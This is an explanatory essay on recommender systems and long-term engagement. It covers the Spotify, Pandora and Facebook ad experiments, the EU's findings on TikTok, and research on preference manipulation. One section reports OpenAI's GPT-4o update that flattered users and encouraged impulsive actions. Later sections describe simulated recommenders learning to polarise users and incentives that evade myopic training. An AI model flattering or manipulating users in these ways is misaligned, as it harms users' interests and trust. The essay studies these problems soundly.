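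The proof requires users to rate more items than the original model has numbers (at least 65 items for a model with 64 numbers), and those items must be varied enough. It also assumes users can give ratings of any size, whereas real sites usually limit them to a scale such as one to five stars. It preserves accuracy only for the predictions the model makes before the user acts. The extra number isn't based on tastes, so later predictions that depend on it could be worse. Still, the result shows that accurate predictions don't require a designer to put items out of reach.

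### Personalised podcasts on Spotify

Unlike audits of what users could find, field experiments measure what users choose. Holtz, Carterette and colleagues (2020), in *The Engagement-Diversity Connection*, analysed an experiment run from 18 April to 2 May 2019 on 852,937 paying Spotify users in 17 countries. None of these users had previously streamed or followed a podcast on the service.

Everyone saw a row of ten podcasts near the top of the Spotify app's home page. For about half the users, a neural network chose the podcasts based on their music listening and demographic information. The others saw the ten most popular podcasts among users of the same gender, age group and country. Spotify designed both lists solely to increase podcast listening.

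Users with personalised lists streamed 28.90% more podcasts. The numbers were small, rising from about 8 podcasts per 100 users to about 10. The increase came from new listeners, as 36.33% more people streamed at least one podcast.

Holtz and colleagues measured the variety of each person's listening with Shannon entropy, using Spotify's 13 podcast categories:

Diversity = −Σ s ln s

Here s is the share of the person's streams in each category. Someone who listens to only one category scores 0, and someone who splits their listening equally between two scores about 0.69. Among people who streamed at least one podcast, average diversity was 11.51% lower with personalised lists.

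Aggregate diversity, which measures how much listeners' mixes of categories differ from the average mix, rose by 5.96%. It can rise while each person's listening becomes less varied. For example, if four people who each listen to both news and comedy become two who listen only to news and two who listen only to comedy, each person's listening is less varied, but they differ more from one another.

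Personalisation drew in extra listeners, who may have had narrower interests from the start, so the 11.51% figure isn't a causal effect. Holtz and colleagues therefore estimated the effect on people who would have streamed a podcast with either list, and found that the diversity of what they streamed fell by 0.070. For this estimate, the researchers assumed that age, gender and account age capture the relevant differences between types of user. People in this group also streamed slightly fewer podcasts, which may explain part of the drop.

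The result also depends on whether the average includes people who streamed nothing. If they are counted as having a diversity of 0, personalisation raised average diversity by 21.16%, because more people listened to something. Personalisation also made streams less concentrated on the most popular podcasts, so the policy that narrowed individual listening spread attention across more providers.

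The experiment didn't test the feedback loop, because Spotify fixed both sets of recommendations in advance and never updated them. Diversity fell by 3.31% even in streams that started elsewhere in the app, which suggests that the recommendations affected what people looked for on their own. But the effects shrank quickly once the experiment ended, and some disappeared, so it didn't show a lasting loss of options. The narrowing seems to have been reversible after two weeks, though it might not be after years.

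### Diversity and retention

If narrow listening makes people leave, a platform that plans for the long term would have a commercial reason to prevent it. Holtz and colleagues cite a 2020 study of Spotify in which Ashton Anderson and colleagues found that users with more diverse listening were less likely to leave and more likely to become paying subscribers. Users whose listening became more diverse over time did so by relying less on algorithmic recommendations.

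This evidence is only correlational. People who love music may both explore more and keep their subscriptions, in which case showing everyone a more varied selection wouldn't make them stay. Holtz and colleagues say that, if the relationship is causal, engagement gains from personalisation could be neutral or harmful for long-run revenue. Google's experiment in hiding random videos provides some causal evidence that a smaller pool reduces the number of satisfied users, but it changed which videos were available rather than how varied people's viewing was.

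### Studies that find little narrowing

Other field experiments have had mixed results. According to Holtz and colleagues, Lee and Hosanagar found in 2019 that introducing a recommender left individual diversity unchanged or slightly higher, while aggregate diversity fell, the reverse of the Spotify result. In a 2019 experiment on a news website by Jörg Claussen and colleagues, individual diversity fell, as it did in the Spotify experiment, and it fell even in parts of the site without personalisation.

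Holtz and colleagues attribute the conflict with Lee and Hosanagar's findings to differences in algorithms, settings and measures. Lee and Hosanagar looked at how sales were distributed across products, whereas the Spotify study looked at categories. A listener who goes from one true-crime podcast to five has a more diverse mix of products but not of categories.

Research on political content is also mixed. Dean and colleagues cite studies in which personalisation had a limited effect on polarisation and could increase the variety of what individuals consumed, but they point out that those studies compared personalisation with cable news or well-known publishers. That comparison is a reasonable test of whether the internet has narrowed people's information, but it doesn't show what a different recommender would do on a platform where an algorithm sorts everything.

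Together, the experiments show that a recommender designed only to increase engagement can reduce the variety of what a person consumes, at least for a while. They don't support a general claim that recommenders have this effect.

### Exploration and user controls

One remedy is to add random recommendations, but this does little to help a user reach a particular item. In the ε-greedy example, raising ε from 0.1 to 0.5 increases an unreachable item's chance of being recommended from 0.0001 to only 0.0005, while the chance for an item the user has pushed to the top falls from 0.9 to 0.5. Random recommendations are more useful for helping the system learn what a user likes. In the cookery and travel example, a few random travel videos would be enough to show that the user likes them.

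Another remedy is to give users more ways to influence the system. Curmei and colleagues suggest a sidebar that invites people to re-rate items from their history. Re-rating was the most effective kind of action in their nearest-neighbour audit. They also cite earlier studies in which users benefited from having control over recommendations.

*Exploration on Demand* (Bianchi, 2025) proposes a switch that lets users ask for more exploration. The system groups films by the meaning of their descriptions and, when the switch is on, takes about two thirds of the list from groups the user has rarely watched. On MovieLens data, this made lists more varied. For lists of ten films and users with 50 films in their history, the average similarity between films in a list fell from 0.34 to 0.26.

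To find out which lists users would prefer, Bianchi asked a language model, DeepSeek-V3, to play 300 users with real viewing histories and choose between a list with exploration and one without.

| Films in each list | Films in the user's history | Chose the exploratory list |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 48.3% |
| 10 | 10 | 37.7% |
| 5 | 50 | 72.7% |
| 10 | 50 | 60.8% |

Exploration was more popular among simulated users with longer histories, which is plausible because they had already seen many films of the kind they usually watched. But the test has serious weaknesses. At most 2% of the exploratory lists contained a film that the real user was known to have liked, compared with 65% to 80% of lists from a standard recommender. Bianchi's system did almost as badly with exploration off, so the simulated users were choosing between two lists that both matched known tastes poorly. The simulated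 users also never operated the exploration switch, so the experiment tested only the lists.

To change what a user sees, a control also has to outweigh the other signals the system collects. Suppose each second of viewing adds 1 point to a topic's score and a tap on "not interested" takes off 10. Someone who watches a dieting video for 30 seconds and then taps the button has still raised the topic's score by 20 points, and will see more dieting videos.

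### The European Commission and TikTok

The European Commission, the EU's executive body, accuses TikTok of much the same problem. On 6 November 2026, it issued preliminary findings under the Digital Services Act, an EU law that requires large platforms to deal with harmful and illegal content. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's 'For You' feed in breach*, it describes a feedback loop in which the more a user interacts with one type of content, the more of it the feed recommends. The Commission calls the result a "rabbit hole effect" and alleges that endless exposure to videos about sadness, isolation or body image can damage mental health, especially among minors and vulnerable adults.

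The charges concern both how TikTok assessed this risk and how it responded. The Commission found that TikTok's attempts to diversify the feed didn't reduce repetition enough, and that the system gave viewing time priority over a user's request to see less of something (The Brussels Times, *EU flags TikTok's algorithm for amplifying mental health and body image risks*, 2026). In the Commission's view, refreshing the feed helps only briefly and "not interested" stops working after a while (Martin, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful 'rabbit holes'*, 2026).

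Officials deliberately focused on videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules. They cited, for example, the "what I eat in a day" trend, which they said could look harmless in a single video but do damage through repetition. A recommender that scores each video separately cannot account for this kind of harm. To do so, it would need a state that includes what the user has already watched and a reward that includes the effect of the whole series.

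The Commission wants TikTok to rely more on users' stated preferences, stop using viewing time as a signal, make its controls easier to find and use, and test the algorithm regularly. Without viewing time, a tap on "not interested" would compete with fewer signals. But the algorithm would also lose information, because every view produces a viewing time, while people rate or flag only some of what they see. Nobody has yet published a test of how a large video feed performs under these rules.

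The evidence is also hard for outsiders to judge. According to Martin, the Commission's investigators studied about 20,000 videos and TikTok's internal records, and consulted specialists in mental health and system design. But the Commission is keeping its specific testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them, so independent researchers can't repeat the tests. Martin also mentions a Bloomberg report that TikTok had kept a control group of about 10% of its users who didn't receive design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure. Comparing that group with everyone else would test more directly whether such changes work.

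TikTok called the findings "fundamentally inaccurate" in a statement quoted in *EU charges TikTok over harmful algorithmic 'rabbit hole' effects* (2026), and said they distorted how its platform works. It also said it gives users "direct and intuitive control over their content experience", which is one of the main points in dispute.

The findings are preliminary. TikTok can examine the Commission's file and reply in writing, and the Commission will consult the European Board for Digital Services. If the Commission then confirms its view, it can issue a non-compliance decision and a fine of up to 6% of TikTok's worldwide annual turnover. In September the Commission had also proposed a separate law, the KIDS Act, which would forbid platforms from relying solely on engagement signals when they recommend content to children. Officials said the TikTok investigation had directly inspired this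 provision.

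## Engagement systems that wear out users' attention and goodwill

Users, like providers, can leave a platform, but few do so all at once. They learn to ignore the ads, switch off notifications or open the app less often, and each step leaves the platform with fewer ways to reach them later. A recommender that maximises immediate clicks or watch time doesn't account for this, because the loss shows up weeks or months later.

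### When the most clickable item is the wrong choice

*Modeling Attrition in Recommender Systems with Departing Bandits* (Ben-Porat, Cohen and colleagues, 2022) describes a simple case. A bandit is a standard model of repeated choice between options with unknown payoffs. In each round, the recommender shows a user an item from some category, and the user clicks with probability P. A user who clicks stays for another round, but one who doesn't click leaves for good with probability Λ.

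If all users have the same tastes, a user leaves in any given round with probability Λ(1 − P). The average stay therefore lasts 1/(Λ(1 − P)) rounds, and the average number of clicks before the user leaves is

P / (Λ(1 − P))

The best policy is to keep showing the category with the highest value of this formula, which need not be the one with the highest click rate. For example:

| Category | Click rate P | Chance of leaving after a miss, Λ | Chance of leaving per round | Average clicks before leaving |
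|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gossip | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 3 |
| Cookery | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.05 | 10 |

A myopic policy shows gossip and gets three clicks per user, while showing cookery would get ten. Cookery is still better with a discount factor γ on each round, provided γ is above about 0.59.

If Λ were the same for both categories, the more clickable category would also be the better one. Click rates mislead only when rejected items from some categories annoy users more than rejected items from others. A platform that records clicks but not departures can't tell whether this is happening.

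Planning ahead can also be correct and worth almost nothing. In another example from Ben-Porat and colleagues, every user leaves at the first item they don't click on, and there are two types of user:

| | Type x (40% of users) | Type y (60% of users) |
|---|---|---|
| Clicks on category 1 | 50% | 28% |
| Clicks on category 2 | 40% | 39% |

The recommender can't observe a user's type. Category 2 is more likely to get a click at first, 39.4% against 36.8%. But each click on it is slight evidence that the user is type x, and the best policy switches to category 1 at the seventh round. A recommender that updated on clicks in the same way but maximised only the chance of the next click would wait for 20 clicks before switching. The best policy switches sooner because type x users stay longest when shown category 1. But it gains less than one click per 50,000 users over always showing category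 2, because fewer than four users in 1,000 stay for seven rounds.

When the recommender has to learn the probabilities, Ben-Porat and colleagues score each policy by the clicks it collects over a user's entire stay. In the cases they solve, the total shortfall compared with the best policy grows roughly with the square root of the number of users, so the average shortfall per user shrinks towards zero, although users who left while the recommender was learning don't come back.

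In the model, every departure is permanent and users always stay after a click. It leaves out users who click, regret it and visit less often, as well as annoyance that builds up over many items. Field experiments have mostly studied this slower kind of loss.

### Learning to ignore ads

Showing more ads raises revenue immediately but can reduce it later, as users click less and visit less often. In *Measuring Long-term Impact of Ads on LinkedIn Feed*, Yan, Tiwana and colleagues (2019) break revenue down into the number of visits, the ads shown per visit, the clicks per ad and the price per click. If a platform shows 10% more ads per visit and nothing else changes, revenue rises by 10%. If users then click on 6% fewer of the ads they see and make 5% fewer visits, revenue ends up about 2% below where it started.

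Google's search-ads group studied users' declining willingness to click on ads, which it calls ads blindness. It calls a growing willingness ads sightedness. An ordinary A/B test can't isolate the change in willingness, even if it runs for months, because users in the test group are responding both to the different ads they see now and to what they learned from earlier ads. The effect of learning is usually much smaller, and seasonal changes in the response to current ads can hide it.

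Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang describe two solutions in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*. One is to show both groups identical ads after the test ends. Any remaining difference must come from what users learned during the test. The drawback is that researchers see no results until the end, often after about three months.

The other solution adds a second group that also sees the new ads but consists of different people every day, drawn from a large pool who normally see the standard ads. Both groups see the same ads on any given day, but only the first has been seeing them all along. The difference in how the two groups behave shows the learning as it happens.

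Google used this design on ten changes to the number and ranking of ads. In each case, users' willingness to click moved gradually towards a new level, at roughly the same rate. *Focus on the Long-Term* (Hohnhold and O'Brien, 2015) attributes the change to the quality of the ads people had already seen or clicked on, meaning the relevance of the ad and of the page it leads to. Google then cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about 50% over two years, and the paper reports that both users and the business benefited.

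The first design found an effect only because users' learned habits outlasted the ads that caused them. But users also learned in the other direction when ads were good, so the loss looks slow to reverse rather than permanent.

LinkedIn ran a similar experiment for three months, varying the minimum gap between ads in its feed from three posts to nine. Around a million members saw each fixed gap. More ads made members less willing to click over time, but this learned effect was much smaller than the immediate one. Less active members changed most, and most of the long-term effects were still growing when Yan and colleagues reported them. The number of people interacting with ordinary posts changed over the long term, but the total number of interactions did not. Heavy users account for most of the activity, so a platform that tracks only the total can miss a decline among occasional users.

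### Twenty-one months on Pandora

The ad experiment on Pandora, an internet radio service, ran for much longer. *Measuring Consumer Sensitivity to Audio Advertising* (Goli, Huang and colleagues, 2024) analysed almost 35 million listeners between June 2014 and April 2016. Pandora put 1% of listeners in each of nine groups and another 10% in a control group. Each of the nine was meant to get a different combination of three, four or six ad breaks an hour and an average of 1, 1.5 or 2 ads per break. Pandora couldn't always find an ad to fill a slot, and the experiment covered only its mobile apps, so these groups actually heard between 2.7 and 5.0 ads an hour, compared with 3.6 for the control group.

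In the final month, people given the most ads listened 2.9% less than the control group, and those given the fewest listened 1.8% more. Each extra ad per hour reduced listening by about 2.1%. Only the total number of ads had much effect, though listeners slightly preferred short, frequent breaks to long, rare ones.

The effect of ads on listening took 12 to 15 months to level off. At the start, a 1% increase in ads reduced listening by about 0.02%, and by the end the reduction was 0.07%. A one-month test would have got the direction right but underestimated the size by a factor of three. In a later experiment on Pandora with more than seven million users, Goli, Reiley and Zhang (2025) also found that listening took over a year to settle, while decisions to buy a subscription settled in less than six months.

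Most of the lost listening came from people opening the app less often, not from shorter sessions. About 42% of the drop came from active listeners tuning in on fewer days, and about 40% from people who didn't listen at all in the final month. Goli and colleagues suggest that session length often depends on something else, such as a commute, and that people gradually notice the ads and change their habits.

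Pandora kept each listener's ad level the same throughout the experiment, so the results don't show whether the people who stopped listening would have returned if it had removed the ads. A response that takes a year to build may take a long time to undo, but that is a guess.

The result does not prove that Pandora was playing too many ads. In the long run, playing 10% more ads per hour reduces listening by 0.7%, so the total number of ads heard still rises by about 9%. Some listeners also avoided the extra ads by paying for a subscription, which benefited Pandora.

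### Changes that look bad at first

A short test is more dangerous when it gets the direction wrong. Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating for the Long Term*, collected examples for a workshop of 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities:

| Change | Early effect | Later effect |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook sent only its more relevant notifications | Time spent fell | Time spent was higher after a year |
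| YouTube ranked "trashy" or tabloid-style videos lower | Watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time had recovered and risen further after three months |
| Facebook removed some quality signals from its ranking for a test group | Views of posts rose by about 0.4% after a month | Overall activity was lower after two years |
| Bing deliberately made its search results worse | Users put more effort into refining their searches | Users came back less often |

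A company that judged the Facebook notification test after a few weeks would have gone back to sending more notifications. Visits dropped at first because there were fewer notifications to prompt them. The later gain suggests that people became more willing to open the app when it interrupted them less. If so, frequent notifications had lost Facebook some goodwill, which it won back over a year.

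Instagram has also cut back on notifications. Meta's *A New Ranking Framework for Better Notification Quality on Instagram* (2025) describes a system that scores notifications lower if they resemble others, for example because they come from the same author. The system sent significantly fewer notifications each day, and users clicked on a larger share of them. A higher click rate is weaker evidence than a year of usage data, because the rate can rise while total clicks fall. If a platform sends ten notifications and gets two clicks, then sends five and gets 1.5 on average, the click rate rises from 20% to 30% while the number of clicks falls by a quarter.

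Users who have switched notifications off are harder to win back. In *Productive, Anxious, Lonely* (2016), people went without notifications for 24 hours, and 22 of them planned to cut down afterwards. Two years later, 59.1% of the 22 were still doing so. But in an earlier study of email alerts, every participant turned them back on. Yan's *Push Notifications* describes disabling notifications or uninstalling the app as the permanent loss of a channel. "Permanent" is a little strong, because users can always change the setting, but the platform can't change it for them or send a notification asking them to. Of the actions in these experiments, this is the closest to irreversible for the platform.

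Reversals like the ones in the table seem to be uncommon. Most workshop participants weren't very worried about them, and thought published accounts exaggerate how often they happen because reversals make better stories. They expected them mainly in changes to content quality, aggressive charging in games and some pricing experiments. In 95% of 200 tests at Netflix, the decision would have been the same after two weeks as after two months. Microsoft reported in 2012 that it couldn't find any test in which a significant result had later become significant in the opposite direction.

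However, the Netflix comparison covers two months, and the gain from fewer Facebook notifications was reported after a year. Companies also tend to stop tests that look very bad early, so the tests that run long enough to show a reversal aren't a fair sample.

Ranking by engagement doesn't generally drive users away. Several platforms have kept some users on feeds sorted mainly by date, and *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (2024) reports that these users spent substantially less time on the platform and were less likely to keep using it, with effects that lasted for months or years. The platforms' normal rankings also include quality signals and other factors, so these results don't show that ranking by predicted engagement alone works well.

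### Facebook without ads

If ads steadily wear out goodwill, people who have never seen them should value a platform more. Since 2013, Facebook has randomly assigned a small share of new accounts to a group that gets almost no ads. By 2022 the group made up 0.5% of all users. In *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (2024), Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues offered 53,166 people in 13 countries between $5 and $100 to give up Facebook for a month, including some with ads and some without. The researchers acted on a randomly selected 2% of the choices, so people had a reason to answer honestly.

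The median user without ads wanted $31.95 and the median user with ads wanted $31.04. This was not statistically significant, and the study would probably have detected a difference of $3.18 or more. But users with ads spent 9.4% less time on Facebook, so the ads did affect behaviour.

Five of the seven authors were current or former employees of Meta, Facebook's owner. The sample represents people who had used Facebook in the previous 30 days, so it excludes anyone whom the ads had already driven away. The study found that ads made little difference to how much the remaining users valued the service.

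Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2026), in *Social Media Advertising Loads as Prices*, ran an experiment without Facebook's help. They recruited 1,810 American users who installed a browser extension, which hid most ads for some of them. These users saw 82% fewer ads, but their active time rose by only 6% over six weeks, and the effect on a combined index of engagement stayed about as small over nineteen weeks.

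For another group, the extension replaced each ad with one that Facebook had chosen for somebody else. The number of ads stayed the same, but in the long run these users spent 13% less time on Facebook. The combined index fell by only 0.03 standard deviations, which is small relative to the ordinary variation in people's use. Still, the result fits Google's finding that the quality of ads matters as well as the quantity. Neither change to the ads affected how much money people wanted to give up Facebook for four weeks.

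### Why the results differ

The studies' estimates of the effect differ less than their headlines suggest. Economists measure the effect as an elasticity, the percentage change in use for each 1% change in ads. Pandora's long-run elasticity for listening was 0.07. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues cite 0.094 for the Facebook group without ads, and their own figures of 6% and 82% imply about 0.07. These numbers aren't strictly comparable, because Pandora varied its ads within a moderate range while the Facebook studies removed nearly all of them, but none of them suggests that users are very sensitive to ads.

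The effect tripled over time on Pandora but stayed steady in the browser experiment. The browser experiment's nineteen weeks may have been too short, since the effect on Pandora was still growing after six months. The browser extension also worked only on desktop computers, so people who also used Facebook on their phones still saw ads there and may not have changed their opinion of the service.

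The kind of ad may matter too. Listeners have to wait for an audio ad to finish before the music resumes, whereas Facebook users can scroll past an ad. A small change in the number of audio ads is hard to notice in a single session, which could explain why listeners took so long to react.

Showing fewer ads can make a search engine less useful, because people who search for a product may want to see who sells it. Stanford Graduate School of Business' *What People Really Think About Search Engine Ads* describes an experiment in which a search engine moved 17% of its most prominent ads to a less visible position for half of the users in a test. Those users went on to search less, and the drop persisted.

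The studies also measured different outcomes. Google measured willingness to click on ads, Pandora measured listening, and Brynjolfsson and colleagues measured how much money people would accept to stop using a service. A user who learns to ignore every ad on a page costs the platform some ad revenue, but may still visit the page as often and value it as much.

### A chatbot that flattered its users

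Short-term feedback can also mislead chatbot developers. On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model it offered in ChatGPT. The update made the model noticeably more sycophantic. As well as flattering users, it validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The company began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

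OpenAI trains its models partly on reward signals, and for this GPT-4o update it had added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* quotes the company's explanation that the change weakened the main reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check". The Decoder reported that ChatGPT's memory feature made the effect stronger. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), the company said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

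OpenAI's standard evaluations and small user trials didn't catch the problem. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company launched the update because the other results looked good. It later called this decision a mistake.

OpenAI could undo the update within days because it still had the earlier model. But restoring it didn't undo whatever users had done on the updated model's advice, and people who had learned to distrust the chatbot's praise may have continued to. The company's account establishes a fault in training but doesn't measure any lasting loss of users or trust.

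OpenAI said it would change how it uses feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction". This could help if people tire of flattery, since ratings collected over several months should show that they do. But if people keep enjoying it, long-term ratings would favour flattery just as short-term ones do, and the problem is using approval as the reward.

### Long holdouts

The most direct way to measure a change's long-term effect is to keep it from a randomly chosen group of users, called a holdout, and compare them with everyone else for months or years. Facebook's group without ads is an example. Such tests are rare compared with short ones. Sigerson and colleagues report that a platform with more than ten million monthly users runs at least 10,000 experiments a year, most lasting three days to three months.

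A short test misses more of a change's effect when people respond slowly. Workshop participants said that when a social media platform changes its ranking, the effect on the number of daily users takes about a month to reach half its final size. If the effect follows the same kind of curve as Google's ad learning, a test would show about 15% of it after a week and 88% after three months. A change that eventually reduces a platform's daily users by 1% would then show a loss of about 0.15% after a week, which is easy to miss or to outweigh with a small rise in clicks.

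Short tests can understate a change's long-term effect as well as overstate it. When Pinterest tested badges, daily users rose by 7% soon after the start, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. In a YouTube experiment, more varied home page recommendations increased the number of people who watched something each day, and the gain grew over more than four months.

Holdouts require engineers to maintain an old version of the product, and if the change is an improvement, some users have to go without it. The comparison also becomes harder to interpret over time because companies keep altering their products. After two years, the difference between the groups may reflect dozens of changes, with no way to tell which ones mattered.

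### Proxies for long-term value

Companies can't wait a year for every decision, so they look for a proxy, something they can measure now that predicts what they care about later. The departing-bandits example shows how this could work inside a recommender. Let V be the value of a user who is still there for the next round. The recommender then scores each category as

P + (1 − Λ(1 − P)) × V

which is the chance of a click now plus the chance that the user stays times what a user who stays is worth. With V = 10, gossip scores 0.6 + 0.8 × 10 = 8.6 and cookery scores 0.5 + 0.95 × 10 = 10, so a recommender that looks only one step ahead makes the right choice. The estimate of V doesn't have to be accurate here, since cookery wins whenever V is above about 0.67. But the recommender does need to know how each category affects the chance that a user leaves.

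The long-term effects of engagement tactics are hard to learn from ordinary usage data. People who watch a lot this week are likely to still be using the platform in six months, but partly because they have more free time, which showing them more videos wouldn't change. On Pandora, methods that relied on natural differences between listeners overestimated the effect of ads on listening hours by a factor of three or more in some cases. They also suggested that more ads would reduce subscriptions, when in fact more ads increased them.

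Sigerson and colleagues therefore recommend learning proxies from past experiments where possible. For each experiment, a company compares the early effect on the proxy with the eventual effect on the outcome it cares about. But if one group happens to contain keener users, both its early and its late figures will be high, and the proxy will seem to predict the outcome even if the change did nothing. One solution is to split each experiment at random into two halves, then take the early effect from one half and the late effect from the other. The change has the same true effect in both halves, but chance differences between groups in one half don't carry over to the other.

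Few companies have enough long experiments to do this well. In practice, it is often hard to find a better proxy than the early value of the outcome itself. To predict daily users in six months, a company looks at daily users this week, perhaps multiplied by a correction factor. The factor would be about three for ads on Pandora, but it would give a badly wrong answer for the browser experiment on Facebook, where the effect didn't grow. The workshop participants generally agreed that a proxy works only for experiments similar to the ones it came from.

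A proxy can also stop working because a company starts to pursue it. Suppose past experiments found that changes bringing more people back on day 7 also left more people using the product on day 60. A team could then send everyone a notification on day 7. More people would return that day, but for a different reason, and the notifications might make them less likely to stay. One workshop participant described this kind of gaming.

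Other failures are harder to spot. Standard methods assume that a change affects long-term outcomes only through what the company measures in the short run, but a permanent change to a ranking algorithm goes on affecting people after the measurement ends. Short tests also include too many heavy users and miss anyone who doesn't visit during the test. On LinkedIn, occasional users' behaviour changed most over time.

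### Staying is not the same as benefiting

Rewarding a recommender for retaining users accounts for some of the harm that click counts miss. But retention still measures what is good for the platform, which can differ from what is good for the user. Facebook users who saw no ads spent more time on the site but didn't value it significantly more. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite their earlier work, in which time spent was only weakly related to the benefit people got.

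Leaving can be a sign that users are looking after themselves. *Understanding Perceptions of Problematic Facebook Use* (2019) found that people who said Facebook harmed their lives and that they had trouble controlling their use were 2.6 times as likely as others to have deactivated their accounts in the previous four weeks. Some may have done it to stop the notifications or to break a habit of checking. They could still come back, because a deactivated account can be reopened. But a recommender rewarded for every day a user returns would get no reward during these breaks, so it would score higher if it found a way to prevent them.

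Asking people how much money they would accept to give up a service comes closer to measuring benefit, but it has a similar weakness. Someone who can't easily stop using an app may ask for a lot of money to give it up, whether or not the app improves their life. A system optimised to keep people for years also has more time to change what they want, which can make them easier to retain without benefiting them more.

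## Why a longer horizon can bring manipulation of users

Lengthening a recommender's horizon to include months of future clicks gives it an incentive to keep its users, but can also give it an incentive to change them. It gets more clicks if people come to want things that are easy to supply.

### The dilemma

The argument has four premises:

1. What a recommender shows people affects what they want later, an effect known as a preference shift.
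2. Some tastes produce more clicks than others, for example because they are stronger or because the platform has more content to match them.
3. The reward counts clicks, whatever has happened to the person's tastes.
4. The system counts future clicks as well as the next one, and can learn how its choices affect them.

If all four conditions are true, the system can raise its total reward by shifting people's tastes. A myopic system doesn't meet the fourth, so it has no incentive to shift tastes in any particular direction. But it still causes shifts by accident, and it doesn't account for the clicks it will lose if users leave.

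Suppose a recommender can show a user one of three things at each step:

| Item | Chance of a click now | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Varied mix | 50% | Nothing changes |
| Clickbait | 60% | The user leaves for good |
| Outrage | 30% | The user permanently acquires a narrow taste for outrage, and clicks on 70% of it from then on |

With a discount factor of γ, showing the varied mix forever is worth 0.5/(1−γ) clicks. Clickbait is worth 0.6, and outrage is worth 0.3 + 0.7γ/(1−γ). Clickbait is the best choice if γ is below 1/6, the varied mix if γ is between 1/6 and 1/2, and outrage if γ is above 1/2. At γ = 0.9, the varied mix is worth 5 clicks and outrage is worth 6.6.

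A longer horizon kept the agent in take-or-keep out of a state it could never leave, but it leads the recommender into such a state because the user clicks more there.

This example has a safe range of discount factors only because clickbait drives users away immediately. Suppose a single clickbait item instead keeps the user for ten steps, with a 60% chance of a click at each, before they leave. The varied mix then beats clickbait only if γ is above about 0.84. Outrage still beats the varied mix whenever γ is above 0.5, so the varied mix is not best at any discount factor.

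A short horizon protects the user from outrage content only because that content gets fewer clicks at first. If the user clicked on 65% of it from the start, even a recommender with a short horizon would show it.

### How an outer loop can undo myopia

Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, study auto-induced distributional shift, meaning changes that a learning system causes in its own data. A recommender can cause such a shift by altering its users' interests or by driving some users away. A shift can also be beneficial, as when a good collision warning reduces the number of collisions in its own data.

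Krueger and colleagues call an incentive "hidden" if a system wouldn't learn to act on it even with unlimited training. Making a recommender myopic is meant to hide the incentive to change users, but other parts of the training process can reveal it again.

In one of their tests, an agent repeatedly chooses whether to cooperate or defect. Cooperating reduces its immediate reward by 1/2 but adds 1 to its reward at the next step. Always cooperating averages 0 per step, and always defecting averages −1/2. The researchers set γ to 0, so the agent should ignore the later benefit and defect, and with ordinary training it almost always did.

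They then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many agents at once and regularly replaces the lowest-scoring fifth with copies of the highest-scoring fifth. Agents that happened to cooperate tended to have higher scores at each comparison, so the outer loop copied them. In large populations the agents often ended up cooperating, although each one still learned with γ = 0.

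Myopia can fail even without an outer loop. In three of five runs with γ = 0, an agent trained with Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action, kept cooperating 80–90% of the time. The agent usually repeated its previous action, so it credited its current cooperation with rewards it had earned by cooperating one step earlier.

The researchers also simulated a news service. Showing users an article always increased their interest in its topic, so every recommender inevitably changed its users. Users came back less often if the top article didn't interest them. Recommenders with population-based training predicted clicks more accurately, but at accuracies above about 60% they also changed users' interests faster and further. Below that level, population-based training was associated with smaller changes.

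Krueger and colleagues tried to hide the incentive again by moving each learner to a different copy of the environment at every step, so that another learner would benefit from any change it made. This "context swapping" reduced cooperation to nearly its ordinary level in the simple tests but didn't work well in the news simulation.

A company could create an outer loop by accident. If it trains several recommenders to predict the next click and keeps the one that retains the most users after six months, it may be selecting the one that changed its users most, even though no recommender planned beyond the next click. The long-term proxies that platforms use to correct for short-sightedness could have the same effect.

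### Polarising simulated users

Under the definition in *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021), a recommender exploits its influence on users' tastes if it would have learned to recommend something different had its recommendations not affected those tastes. The outrage policy meets this definition because, without the change in taste, outrage would get fewer clicks than the varied mix at every step.

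In Kasirzadeh and Evans's simulation, a recommender showed each user 30 political articles, one at a time, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source. Seeing articles from the opposing side made users more likely to click on articles from their own side. Kasirzadeh and Evans based this effect, in heavily simplified form, on research suggesting that exposure to opposing views can increase polarisation.

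A Q-learning recommender learned a policy with three stages. With left-wing users, it used roughly the first quarter of the session to identify their political leaning. In the second quarter it mostly showed them right-wing articles, which they rarely clicked. In the second half it showed them left-wing articles, which they were by then more likely to click. It did the reverse with right-wing users, and it applied the same policy to users it hadn't encountered in training. With the centrist user, whose tastes it couldn't shift, it recommended what the user already liked.

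A crude policy that recommended at random for ten steps and then stuck with the most successful source earned about as many clicks as the trained recommender. Polarising users therefore brought little extra reward, yet the recommender learned to do it every time the researchers retrained it. A designer who looked only at total clicks could miss the difference between the two policies.

The simulation shows that a learning algorithm can find and use an effect like this if it exists. It isn't evidence about how strong the effect is in real people.

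### Estimating and penalising preference shifts

In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems* (2022), Carroll, Dragan and colleagues propose forecasting how a recommender will change people's tastes before anyone launches it. They train a neural network on records of what earlier recommenders showed and what users chose. The network estimates each user's current tastes, and they use this estimate and an assumed rule for how people choose to predict the user's next choice. To forecast the effect of a new recommender, they let it make a recommendation, add the predicted choice to the user's history and repeat.

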